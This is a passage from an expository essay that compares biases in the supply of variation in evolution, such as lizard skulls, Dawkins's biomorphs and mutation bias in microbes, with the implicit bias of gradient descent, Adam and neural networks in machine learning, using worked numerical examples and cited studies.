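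This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for its first half is weak. On the scale that Horta-Lacueva and colleagues used, the two kinds of wall lizard differed by 0.015 in their neural crest bones and by 0.012 in their mesoderm bones. Even when only one of two such differences is significant, the two may not differ significantly from each other. The contrast across the whole family is much clearer, but it does not by itself show that links to colour and behaviour slowed the neural crest bones.

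The links may also loosen in some lineages. Horta-Lacueva and colleagues used a statistical model to look for branches of the family tree where the neural crest bones had become more or less able to evolve, and found a few such shifts, including some in other wall lizards and in *Timon*, where males and females can differ markedly. They suggest that changes in sexual selection caused the shifts. If so, the lizards are another case of selection altering a bias. But the model infers these shifts from the shapes of living species, and nobody has measured how mutations affect the skull in each lineage.

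In mammals and birds, neural crest cells also produce both bone and pigment, but studies of their skulls have found the opposite pattern from lizards, with faster evolution in the neural crest bones. If links between face, colour and behaviour limit long-term change in lizards, something must weaken or outweigh those links in mammals and birds. Horta-Lacueva and colleagues mention that several of the mesoderm bones in lizards harden relatively late in development and so may remain easier to alter, which might contribute to the lizard pattern.

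## Dawkins's biomorphs: common variants against fitter ones

Biologists rarely know both how often mutation produces a form and how much fitter that form would be, but they can set both in a computer model. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) does this with biomorphs, branching figures that Richard Dawkins used in *The Blind Watchmaker* to show how much selection can achieve in small steps.

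### From nine numbers to a figure

A biomorph has nine genes, each a whole number. The first eight set the directions and lengths of the lines, and the ninth sets how many times the figure branches. The drawing starts with a vertical trunk. Two lines grow from its end, two more grow from the end of each of those, and so on. The left side always mirrors the right. A mutation raises or lowers one gene by one. Dawkins looked at the mutants on a screen, picked one to breed from, and repeated this until he had the shape he wanted.

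Martin and colleagues let the first eight genes range from −3 to 3 and the ninth from 1 to 8, and drew all 46,118,408 resulting genotypes. They counted two figures as the same form if both filled the same squares of a 30-by-30 grid. This left about 9.8 million forms, with an average of fewer than five genotypes each. But about 9 million of them had only two genotypes each, while a few had 100,000 or more.

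Much of this inequality comes from the ninth gene, which sets how many times a figure branches. When a figure branches only a few times, some of the other genes have no effect on it. Each of those genes can take any of its seven values, which multiplies the number of genotypes for that figure by seven. The total then doubles, because swapping left and right leaves a symmetrical figure unchanged.

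| Ninth gene | Other genes that affect the figure | Genotypes per figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 of 8 | about 34,000 |
| 3 | 5 of 8 | 686 |
| 4 | 7 of 8 | 14 |
| 5 to 8 | 8 of 8 | 2 |

These numbers come from a simplified calculation that counts every change to a line as a new form. When Martin and colleagues compared the drawings themselves and kept the ninth gene at 8, some forms still had far more genotypes than others. For example, if the three genes for sideways direction are all zero, the figure is a vertical line for almost any values of the other genes.

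They also estimated how short a description of each image could be. Complex forms, those that needed long descriptions, all had few genotypes, while some simple forms had many and others had few. Most of the biomorphs Dawkins chose to illustrate are complex and probably have about two genotypes each. The bias would hardly matter if selection acted only among figures like those.

### Two fitter forms

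To see what the bias does under selection, Martin and colleagues started with 500 biomorphs of one form and made every other form fatal except two, both fitter than the starting form. The fitter of the two was rarer. About 1 mutation in 5,000 produced it, compared with 1 in 100 for the other. At the mutation rate they used, the common form should arise about once every 230 generations and the rare one about once every 12,000.

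In 1,000 simulations of each combination of fitness advantages, the rare form was unlikely to take over first under any combination. It usually had not appeared by the time the common form had spread, and making it fitter could not make it appear sooner. The rare form did slightly better when the common form had only a small advantage, because the common form then took longer to spread.

The simulations stopped at the first takeover. No single mutation could turn the common form into the rare one, so the population would probably have kept the common form for a long time. This is partly because Martin and colleagues had made all the other forms fatal, so the population could not reach the rare form through them.

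Rare forms can still be reached. Dawkins once bred an insect-like biomorph, failed to write down its genes, and found it again only after a long search. Martin and colleagues picked a similar beetle, which only four of 46 million genotypes produce. The shortest route to it from a dot takes 13 mutations. About 18 mutations are possible at each step, so the chance of following one particular route at random is about 1 in 20 million billion. A breeder who can recognise and keep each useful step has a far better chance. Dawkins did find his insect again, so no strict constraint ruled it out, but his long search is what one would expect if development seldom produced it.

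### The odds that a form succeeds first

A new mutant begins as a single individual, and even a fitter one usually leaves no lasting descendants, through bad luck. If its advantage, *s*, is small, its chance of spreading through the population is about 2*s*. In a population of *N* individuals where a fraction *u* of births are new mutants of a certain form, that form arises *Nu* times per generation and succeeds about 2*Nus* times. When successes are so rare that they come one at a time, the odds that the first one is form 1 and not form 2 are

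(*u*₁ × *s*₁) / (*u*₂ × *s*₂)

Suppose that form 1 arises once in 100,000 births and has an advantage of 1%, while form 2 arises once in 10 million births and has an advantage of 10%. In a population of 1,000, form 1 appears about every 100 generations and has a 2% chance of spreading each time, so it spreads about once in 5,000 generations. Form 2 appears about every 10,000 generations and has a chance of about 20%, so it spreads about once in 50,000. Form 1 has a tenth of the advantage but arises 100 times as often, so it is about 10 times as likely to spread first.

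In this formula, doubling how often a form arises has the same effect as doubling its advantage. But no mutant can have more than a 100% chance of spreading. The smallest advantage that Martin and colleagues gave the common biomorph was 2%, which gives it about a 4% chance of spreading. A rare mutant that was certain to spread would be only 25 times as likely to do so, which is not enough to make up for arising 51 times less often. In the simulations, the advantages mattered even less than the formula implies, because the formula assumes that each form arises at a constant rate, when the rate actually depends on which of the starting form's many genotypes the population happens to have.

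Development affects the odds through *u*. *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause* (Stoltzfus, 2018) gives an example in which mutations in any of four genes produce one form and mutations in only one gene produce another. Even if all five genes mutate equally often, the first form arises four times as often. The formula is the same whether the inequality comes from the chemistry of DNA or from how embryos grow.

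### Why mutation need not overpower selection

For most of the twentieth century, biologists seemed to have proof that mutation could not direct evolution. Ronald Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane, two founders of population genetics, compared the rates at which mutation and selection change the frequency of a gene variant. If mutation creates a harmful variant in one gene copy in 100,000 per generation and the variant lowers fitness by 1%, selection keeps its frequency at about the mutation rate divided by the reduction in fitness, or one copy in 1,000. Since mutation rates are nearly always much lower than the strength of selection, Fisher concluded that theories in which mutation directs evolution "must be set aside". The 1985 paper on developmental constraints said that this position should be re-examined, but did not offer a different calculation.

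Yampolsky and Stoltzfus (2001), in *Bias in the Introduction of Variation as an Orienting Factor in Evolution*, replied that the argument assumes the variants are already present. When they are, mutation only converts a few copies of one into the other, which is a weak effect. But if neither of two useful variants exists yet, selection cannot favour either until mutation produces it. Selection favours both variants, so mutation does not have to work against it.

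Stoltzfus tested this with simulations in which one variant had twice the advantage of the other. When he made selection on both variants up to 200 times stronger, the effect of the mutation bias stayed the same. Lowering the mutation rate brought the results closer to the formula. If the bias worked by resisting selection, both changes should have weakened its effect.

The effect of mutation bias disappears when the variants are already common enough. When Stoltzfus started both at a frequency of just 0.5%, even a thousandfold bias in mutation made essentially no difference. An advantage twice as large gives a new mutant only twice the chance of spreading, but once both variants are established, the fitter one nearly always wins.

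Large populations can have a similar effect without any initial variation, because a second useful mutant often arises before the first has taken over. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* (Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues, 2023) describes simulations that measured the influence of mutation bias on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (fully proportional). The influence was close to 1 when the population size times the mutation rate was 0.0001, and it fell towards 0 mostly as that product rose from 0.01 to 1.

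In a 2022 commentary, the biologist Erik Svensson argued that mutation bias is unlikely to overpower selection except under special conditions, such as small populations, weak selection or little existing variation. In *Misrepresenting biases in arrival*, Cano, Couce and colleagues reject most of these conditions and object that a fitter variant cannot be overpowered if it has not yet arisen. They seem right about this, since selection was not weak in Stoltzfus's simulations. But they accept that the classical reasoning holds when evolution only changes the frequencies of existing variants. So how much this bias matters in nature depends on how often adaptation has to wait for new mutations. It probably mattered little during the ten generations of butterfly breeding, which mostly sorted variants the stock already had, though mutation may have influenced which variants those were.

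### Tests in microbes

Microbes allow the most direct test, which is to alter the supply of variants and leave selection alone. Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues describe an experiment on two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that had lost the ability to move. One strain adapted through the same mutation in the same gene in more than 95% of cases, while the other adapted through mutations in various genes. The first strain had a hotspot, a stretch of DNA where that mutation happens unusually often. It stopped relying on the mutation when researchers removed the hotspot without changing the protein the gene encodes, and the other strain began to rely on the mutation when they built the hotspot into it.

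The studies of fly wings and nematodes lack this kind of evidence. Both strains could have adapted in other ways, so the direction claim describes the result better than the constraint claim does. Another experiment, on antibiotic resistance in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, fits the formula fairly well. Eleven resistance mutations arose at rates that differed 30-fold, while their chances of spreading differed only about twofold. How often each one evolved was roughly proportional to its mutation rate, and the most frequent was not the fittest.

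Less direct evidence also comes from nature. Changes of one DNA letter to another are either transitions or transversions, and transitions happen more often. Twice as many transversions are possible, so without any bias we would expect two for every transition. Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues report 132 transitions and 99 transversions across ten cases where animals, plants, fungi or viruses had repeatedly evolved the same adaptation, such as resistance to a poison.

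A lasting bias may also use up the useful mutations it favours. In *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025) engineered strains of *E. coli* whose single-letter mutations ranged from 97% transitions to 98% transversions. Ordinary *E. coli* is biased towards transitions. According to *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, strains with the opposite bias had access to more kinds of beneficial mutation, while a stronger version of the usual bias reduced the supply of beneficial mutations by up to a factor of ten. A bias that once helped a population adapt could therefore slow its adaptation later.

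All these experiments altered or measured mutation in DNA, not the development of a body. They show that differences in how often variants arise can determine which adaptation evolves, but not how often embryonic development produces differences large enough to do so.

### Why simple forms might be common

The bias towards simple biomorphs may be an example of a more general pattern, which Martin and colleagues explain with a monkey at a keyboard. To type "01" 500 times in a row, the monkey would have to hit 1,000 correct keys. If a computer runs whatever the monkey types, the 21 characters of "print '01' 500 times;" are enough. A random 1,000-character text has no such shortcut. Genes resemble the program more than the output, because mutations change the instructions and development carries them out.

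The Kolmogorov complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No method can calculate this for every output, so researchers estimate it by how far the output can be compressed. The estimate, *K*(*x*), sets an approximate upper limit on the probability that a random genotype produces form *x*:

P(*x*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*x*) − *b*)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the system. If *a* is 1, each extra bit of description halves the limit. This might happen because, as the biomorph table shows, a simple figure uses only a few genes, and the many possible values of the unused genes all produce the same figure.

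Researchers have found this simplicity bias in models of RNA, protein complexes and gene networks, and also in neural networks. The RNA result is the most striking because it includes molecules from nature. An RNA molecule folds into a shape by sticking to itself. Martin and colleagues cite a study of working RNAs 126 letters long, which had 68 shapes when described in broad outline. All 68 were among the 96 shapes that random sequences produce most often, out of about a trillion possible shapes. With a bias this strong, the constraint and direction claims can both be true. Production rates predict which shapes evolve, and most of the others may be too rare for selection ever to act on them.

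The formula gives only an upper limit on how common a form can be, so a simple form can be much rarer than that. It also does not imply that evolution makes organisms simpler. Any particular complex form is usually rare, but there are so many of them that a random mutation may still be likely to produce one, and selection may favour it.

Evolution rarely starts from a random genotype. For one biomorph with an unusually wide range of mutants, a single mutation could reach only 261 other forms, and more than 99.99% were out of reach. Dingle and colleagues therefore tested a version of the limit for the probability that a mutation turns form *x* into form *y*:

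P(*x* → *y*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*y*|*x*) − *b*)

Here *K*(*y*|*x*) is the extra information needed to describe *y* given *x*. If *x* is "abb" and *y* is "abbabbabb", very little is needed, since *y* is *x* repeated three times. Under the formula, a mutation can be likely only if the new form is simple or similar to the old one.

They tested this on models of a daily body clock, gene regulation, seal teeth, self-assembling tiles and folded proteins. In most of the models, the probability of a change tended to fall as the extra information increased. In several, the upper limit also fell roughly as predicted, in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They seldom predicted the line's slope correctly, so the method is better at estimating which of two mutants is more likely than how likely either one is.

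The gene-regulation model showed no overall bias towards simple forms and only a weak one in the changes between them. Its rules were a table of 225 random numbers, while each genotype had only 15 binary digits, so the form depended more on the rules than on the genotype. According to the theory, the limit should hold only when the rules are simple compared with the genotypes. In the protein model, Dingle and colleagues found no overall simplicity bias and no clear evidence of one in the changes. They suggest that the proteins may have been too short, the differences in frequency too small, or the compression method unable to detect the relevant patterns.

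## Linear models: which perfect fit gradient descent chooses

The simplest case in which many settings of a model fit the data perfectly has two parameters and one training example. Suppose that a model multiplies the inputs 2 and 1 by two weights, *a* and *b*, and adds the results, and that the right answer is 5. Any pair of weights with

2*a* + *b* = 5

fits perfectly. Infinitely many pairs do, such as (2, 1), (2.5, 0) and (0, 5), and the example gives no reason to choose one over another.

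Gradient descent ends at a particular pair all the same. If the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is half the squared error,

*L* = ½(2*a* + *b* − 5)²

then its slope is 2(2*a* + *b* − 5) for *a* and 2*a* + *b* − 5 for *b*. The slope for *a* is always twice the slope for *b*, so every step changes *a* by twice as much as *b*. The weights can only move back and forth along the direction (2, 1).

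If the weights start at (0, 0) and the step size is 0.1, they move to (1, 0.5) and then to (1.5, 0.75). Each step halves the remaining error, so the weights converge to (2, 1). If the weights start at (1, 0), the model's output is 2 and has to rise by 3. Moving the weights by *t* times (2, 1) raises the output by 5*t*, so *t* is 0.6 and the weights end at (2.2, 0.6).

Each end point is the perfect fit nearest to where the weights started. The perfect fits form a line, and gradient descent moves the weights along the direction (2, 1), which is at right angles to that line, so it takes the shortest path there.

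Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, give the general result for linear models. Each example adds a multiple of its own inputs to the gradient, so the weights can move only in directions that combine the examples' inputs. With 1,000 weights and 100 examples, the weights never move in at least 900 independent directions. Gradient descent can reach only one perfect fit, the one nearest to the starting weights. This holds for any step size at which training succeeds, and also when each step uses only a random subset of the examples. If the weights start at zero, the nearest perfect fit is the one with the smallest Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), even though the loss does not penalise large weights.

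### Fixed and random starting points

Steps along (2, 1) leave *a* − 2*b* unchanged. This quantity is 0 at both (0, 0) and (2, 1) but 2.5 at (2.5, 0), so a run from (0, 0) can never reach (2.5, 0). This restriction depends on the starting point. A run from (0.5, −1) ends at exactly (2.5, 0), and every other perfect fit is also the end point of some run.

Whether the constraint claim or the direction claim describes this better therefore depends on whether the starting weights are fixed. From a fixed start, gradient descent rules out every perfect fit except one. Researchers usually start from random weights, which makes every perfect fit possible but some much more likely than others. If both weights start at random values from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about 68% of runs will end within a distance of 1 from (2, 1), and only about one in 130,000 will end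 at least as far away as (0, 5). These unequal rates fit the direction claim, but the distant fits are also rare enough to satisfy the weaker form of the constraint claim. For the butterflies' shared colour threshold, the choice between the two claims depended on the time scale instead.

The distribution of starting values also matters in some larger models. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, Jin and Montúfar (2020) studied very wide networks with one hidden layer. Gradient descent trains these networks to fit data points with a smooth curve, and where the curve can bend sharply between the points depends on the distribution of the initial parameters.

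### Separating two classes

The starting weights matter less when a model sorts examples into two classes. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the inputs and predicts one class if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative. Let *m* be this sum, with its sign reversed for examples of the negative class, so a positive *m* means a correct prediction. The usual logistic loss for one example is log(1 + e^(−*m*)), which keeps falling as *m* grows but never reaches zero.

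Suppose the data are separable, meaning that some set of weights classifies every example correctly. Doubling those weights doubles every *m* and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize the loss, and training makes the weights grow without limit. Doubling the weights doesn't change the predictions, which depend only on the direction of the weights.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction approaches the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples. This happens because of the exponential in the loss, which makes an example with an *m* of 10 contribute about 22,000 times as much to the gradient as one with an *m* of 20. As the weights grow, nearly all further change comes from the examples closest to the boundary, which determine the maximum-margin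 separator.

The theorem holds for any starting point, provided the steps are small enough. For example, suppose the inputs are again (2, 1), but the weighted sum now only has to be positive. With a single example, the maximum-margin direction is (2, 1). Starting from (1, 0), the weights become (1 + 2*t*, *t*). The initial 1 remains, but its effect on the direction shrinks as *t* grows.

This takes a very long time, because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the weights grow. With a step size of 1, the weights reach (3, 1), 8 degrees from the final direction, after about 220 steps. They reach (5, 2), 5 degrees away, after about 33,000 steps, and (7, 3), still more than 3 degrees away, after 4.8 million. In general, Soudry and colleagues found that the loss falls in proportion to 1/*t* after *t* steps, while for almost all datasets the gap in direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/log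 *t*. They suggest that this slow change in direction is why further training can help after a model already classifies every training example correctly.

Real training runs stop, so the result's independence from the initial parameters is partly an artefact of taking the limit of infinite training. Vardi (2022) points out in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that in some linear networks the size of the initial parameters strongly affects the result if training stops at a fixed loss, even one as low as 10⁻¹⁰.

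### Changing the optimizer

Gradient descent is only one optimizer, or rule for turning gradients into steps. Adam, which is standard for training language models, divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. In the regression example, the gradient for *a* is always twice the gradient for *b*. The division removes this difference, so Adam changes both weights equally. Starting from (0, 0), it moves in the direction (1, 1) and ends at (5/3, 5/3).

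Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, proved a more general version of this. If the data allow a perfect fit with weights that are all the same size and have certain signs, Adam and two related optimizers reach that fit when they start from zero. In the example, this fit is further from the start than (2, 1), but its largest weight is smaller. Gradient descent and Adam have the same data, loss and start, so the difference must come from the optimizer. But you can't tell from the end point alone which optimizer produced it, because Adam starting from (1, 0) ends at (2, 1), where gradient descent ends from (0, 0).

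Wilson and colleagues thought that Adam's preference was usually the worse one. They constructed data in which one input is the correct label (1 or −1), two inputs are always 1, and every other input is useful for only one training example. If most training examples are positive, Adam's relatives give the first three inputs equal weight. The weighted sum for a new example is proportional to the label plus 2, which is always positive, so the model classifies every new example as positive. Gradient descent makes no errors on this data. However, *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) found that methods like Adam predicted better than gradient descent more often than not in simulated linear problems. So neither preference is better in general, and constructed examples can favour either.

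For classification, the evidence on Adam at first seemed contradictory because proofs differed in how they treated the stability constant, a tiny number that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. Soudry and colleagues trained a linear classifier with Adam for two million passes through the data, and it did not approach the usual maximum-margin separator. Later proofs showed that Adam maximizes a different margin, measured relative to the largest weight instead of the Euclidean norm. Other proofs showed that it ends at the usual separator.

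Fan and Szepesvári (2026) reconciled these results in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* by showing that Adam does one and then the other. While the gradients are much larger than the constant, Adam behaves as described above, and in the one-example case its weights grow along (1, 1). As the loss falls, the gradients eventually become smaller than the constant. Adam then divides every weight's step by nearly the same number, so it behaves like gradient descent and its weights begin to turn towards (2, 1).

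By then the weights are large and the steps are tiny, so the turn takes far longer than everything before it. If the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/√*t*, the time until Adam starts to behave like gradient descent grows only with the square of the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the constant, but the time to get reasonably close to the usual separator grows as a power of 1/ε. Since ε is typically 10⁻⁸, many runs would end long before that, and Adam's eventual limit is a poor guide to the classifiers they produce.

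The preference also depends on how many examples Adam uses at each step. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, studied Adam without the constant, using one example at a time. They constructed data where all of an example's inputs have the same absolute size, such as (2, 2, 2, −2). Each example's gradient is then equally large for every weight, so dividing by its size no longer favours some weights over others. With one example per step, Adam approached the usual maximum-margin separator, whereas with the whole dataset at each step, it maximized the margin relative to the largest weight.

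The step size can matter as well. Gronich and Vardi's *Watch Your Step* (2026) examines deep linear networks, which multiply several layers of weights but still compute a weighted sum of the inputs. With more than two layers and a constant step size, no squared norm describes which solution Adam favours across all datasets and starting points. Adam still maximizes a kind of margin, but how much each parameter counts towards it depends on the course of the run, and the final direction depends on the starting point. For an ordinary linear classifier, Adam still favours a large margin relative to the largest weight, although the proof for a constant step size requires an extra condition on the gradients.

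Speaking of "the" implicit bias of Adam is therefore slightly misleading, because the preference is a property of the whole training procedure, including the step sizes and when training stops.

### Changing the parameters

We can also write the same model with different parameters, without changing gradient descent or the data. Suppose *a* = *p*² − *q*² and *b* = *r*² − *s*², and training adjusts *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*. The model can still represent every pair of weights. If all four parameters start at the same value, α, then *a* and *b* both start at 0, whatever α is.

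*Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023) derives where gradient descent with very small steps ends in models like this. For the example 2*a* + *b* = 5, its formula gives the following end points.

| Initial value of the four parameters (α) | Final (*a*, *b*) |
|---|---|
| 10 | (2.00, 1.00) |
| 1 | (2.04, 0.92) |
| 0.1 | (2.42, 0.16) |
| 0.01 | (2.49, 0.02) |

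The speed at which *a* responds to the error is proportional to *p*² + *q*², and the speed for *b* to *r*² + *s*². When α is large, these sums barely change during training and stay about equal, so the result is the same as for ordinary weights. When α is small, a weight that has already grown responds faster. The slope for *a* is twice as steep, so *a* grows faster early on and ends up accounting for nearly all of the fit. As α shrinks, the end point approaches (2.5, 0), which has the smallest possible sum of absolute weights.

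This preference is useful when only a few inputs matter. Gerbelot and colleagues give an example with 100 training cases and 1,000 inputs, only five of which affect the answer. The model predicts new cases well when α is small but poorly when α is large, because a large α spreads the weight over too many inputs. Reaching the smallest sum almost exactly may require an exponentially small α, though a rougher approximation is often good enough.

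Before training, the models in all four rows of the table output 0 for every input. They differ only in how their outputs respond when the parameters change. Similarly, the two artificial gene networks in *E. coli* made the same stripe but responded differently to mutations.

These results are much harder to extend to nonlinear networks. Many networks use ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Vardi describes a proof that even for a single ReLU unit, no fixed measure of the weights can pick out the perfect fit that gradient descent reaches from zero, unless it ranks all nonzero weights equally. The fit's norm is at most twice the smallest possible, so the preference for small weights still holds approximately. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) reports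 that gradient descent misses the smallest-norm fit even from a vanishingly small start, unless there are very many units. But the simple rule still holds for some nonlinear models. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) finds that networks whose units square their inputs do end at the perfect fit closest to the start. Experiments on deep networks are needed to determine how much this matters in practice.

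### How the comparison with evolution works

Preconditioned gradient descent has the same form as Lande's equation for evolution, Δz̄ = **G**β, with lower loss in place of higher fitness. Lande's equation multiplies the direction in which fitness rises fastest by a matrix of genetic variation. Preconditioned gradient descent, as Gerbelot and colleagues describe it, multiplies the direction in which the loss falls fastest by a fixed matrix.

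Suppose that **G** is constant and that fitness depends only on 2*a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are now the averages of two traits, and is highest when this sum equals 5. A population that starts at (0, 0) with equal variances and no covariance will evolve to (2, 1). With the covariance of 0.8 from the limb example, it will evolve in the direction (2.8, 2.6) and end at about (1.71, 1.59). Both end points are equally fit, and they differ only because the supply of variation differs.

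The two fields measure "bias" against different baselines. The first population's variation is isotropic, so it has no developmental bias, but it still ends at (2, 1) rather than elsewhere on the line. A machine-learning researcher would call that an implicit bias, because the baseline in that field is no preference among the perfect fits. An implicit bias is therefore not by itself evidence of anything like a biased supply of variants.

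The closest counterparts of development are the parts of training that can change the outcome while the data and the loss stay the same. The starting point resembles the ancestral genotype, and the parameterization resembles the genotype-phenotype map because it determines how changing the parameters changes the model's output. The optimizer resembles **G** because it stretches some directions of change and shrinks others. Researchers can change any of these and train again, an experiment biologists could do for bacteria with a mutation hotspot but not for flies or lizards.

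The comparison with evolution fails when it comes to how changes arise. Gradient descent computes each step from the error, so producing a change and selecting it are not separate stages. It never has to wait for a useful change to appear, whereas the simulated populations had to wait for the rare biomorph.

A closer imitation of evolution would change both weights slightly at random and keep the change only if the error falls. If the changes were equally likely in every direction, the weights would on average follow the same path as gradient descent, from (0, 0) to (2, 1), because movements along the line of perfect fits don't affect the error and would cancel out. If the random changes to *a* and *b* had a correlation of 0.8, the average end point would be (1.71, 1.59), as Lande's equation predicts. But individual searches would scatter along the line, and any of them could end near (2.5,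 0), which gradient descent can never reach from (0, 0) because it follows the gradient exactly. A lineage that depends on random mutations would not face this barrier.

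## Networks that can fit noise: whether training or architecture favours simple solutions

Most evidence about which perfect fit to the training data a deep network reaches comes from experiments on image classifiers. The best-known of these addressed whether such networks can represent only sensible functions. If they could, it would hardly matter which perfect fit training found.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that neural networks can fit a great deal of noise by training several of them on random labels. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. They replaced each training label with one drawn at random and otherwise trained as before. The table gives their results without regularization (techniques that discourage overfitting).

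| Network | Parameters | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.5% | 99.3% |

Every network in the table also fitted the true labels perfectly. Networks trained on random labels scored about 10% on the test photographs, which is chance. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network needs only 2*n* + *d* parameters to fit any labelling of *n* examples with *d* inputs each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000, far fewer than any of these networks has.

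A network that has memorised random labels gets the original training labels wrong, so strictly it does not count as a solution to the original task. But Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels, and the networks again fitted all of them. When half the labels are random, the trained network fits the 25,000 photographs with true labels perfectly but misclassifies about nine-tenths of the others. So the architecture does not rule out solutions that fit correctly labelled training data but generalise badly.

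### Starting from a bad place

Ordinary training seldom produces a network that fits its training data but does poorly on new data. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, produced such networks by choosing where training started. They copied each training image several times, blacked out random pixels in the copies, and gave every copy a random label. Once a network had learned these labels, they trained it on the original images with the true labels, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples.

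The next table shows average test accuracy over five runs for ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was essentially 100% in every case.

| Training method | Ordinary random start | Bad start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With randomly cropped and flipped images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
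| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

With plain SGD, two networks with the same architecture and the same perfect training score differed by almost 29 points on new photographs. Plain SGD seems to have changed the network from the bad start little more than fitting the training data required. The distance the weights moved, divided by the size of the final weights, was about 0.2 from the bad start and 0.95 from an ordinary one. This resembles the linear case, where gradient descent ends at the perfect fit nearest to its start, although Liu and colleagues did not show that their networks ended at the very nearest. With all three additions, the relative distance from the bad start was 12.4, but this figure is hard to compare with the others because the penalty shrinks the final weights used as the divisor.

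The results of Liu and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that explicit regularization plays a much larger part in the success of big networks than researchers had thought. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, does not penalise complicated functions, but it undid nearly all the damage on its own. Plain SGD also reached 85% from an ordinary start without regularization, in line with Zhang and colleagues' finding that regularization helps but is not necessary. The experiment does show that plain SGD's tendency to find good solutions depends on where it starts.

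### Ruling solutions out or ranking them

Fitting data with straight lines only is a restriction bias. Allowing any curve, but choosing the straightest one that fits, is a preference bias. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls the second kind a soft inductive bias and argues that it explains the random-label results without any new theory. (This is Andrew Gordon Wilson, not the Wilson whose work on Adam came up earlier.)

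Wilson's main example is a polynomial with many terms,

*f*(*x*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*x*² + … + *w*_J *x*^J

trained to reduce its misfit to the data plus a penalty of γ^*j* *w*_j² for each term, where γ is greater than 1. Higher powers of *x* therefore cost more. Suppose that γ is 10, that fitting the data takes priority, and that the curve has only the terms *w*₁*x* and *w*₂*x*². A single data point at (1, 1) requires *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1, and the cheapest choice is *w*₁ = 10/11 and *w*₂ = 1/11, which is nearly a straight line. If a second point lies at (2, 2), the weights become (1, 0), a perfectly straight line. If it lies at (2, 4) instead, they become (0, 1), because only the curve fits.

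Wilson compared three polynomials on three problems of different complexity: a 2nd-order one, an ordinary 15th-order one and a 15th-order one with the rising penalty. The penalised polynomial matched or beat the other two on every problem, with every amount of data. A penalised 150th-order polynomial described both simple and complicated patterns reasonably well and could still fit pure noise, much as the image networks had.

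Wilson thinks restrictions are unnecessary and often harmful, because real data may obey a rule only approximately. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. It is equivalent to a fully connected network with some weights deleted and others forced to be equal. A softer design would penalise departures from that pattern but allow them when they fit the data better. Wilson cites experiments in which such designs matched the strict ones when the rule held exactly and clearly beat them when it held only roughly or not at all.

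The polynomial example shows that a preference for simple solutions is enough to produce this behaviour, but not where a network's preference comes from. Wilson wrote the penalty into the loss, as Kouvaris and colleagues wrote a penalty on gene interactions into fitness, but the networks in the first table had no such penalty.

### A guarantee that depends on prior probability

Older theory guarantees good predictions only when the set of functions a model can represent is small in a certain sense, and a network that can fit random labels fails that condition. Wilson relies on a different bound, which theorists have known for decades. Call each function the model can compute a hypothesis, *h*, and give each one a prior probability, *P*(*h*), before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

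*R*(*h*) ≤ *R̂*(*h*) + √[(log 1/*P*(*h*) + log 1/δ) / 2*n*]

where *R*(*h*) is its error rate on new examples, *R̂*(*h*) its error rate on the training examples, and *n* the number of those examples.

The proof starts with one hypothesis chosen in advance. The chance that *n* random examples understate its error by more than ε is at most e^(−2*n*ε²). If each hypothesis is allowed a chance δ*P*(*h*) of failing this way, the chance that any of them fails is at most δ, because the priors add up to 1. Setting e^(−2*n*ε²) equal to δ*P*(*h*) and solving for ε gives the square root in the formula.

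The bound depends on the prior probability of the hypothesis that training found, not on the total number of hypotheses. A common prior halves the probability for each extra bit in the shortest description of the hypothesis, as in the simplicity bias of the biomorphs. With 50,000 training examples, no training errors and δ at 5%, the bound gives the following.

| Bits needed to describe the hypothesis | Guaranteed maximum error |
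|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 26% |
| 100,000 | 83% |
| 166,000 (a typical random labelling in ten classes) | over 100%, so no guarantee |

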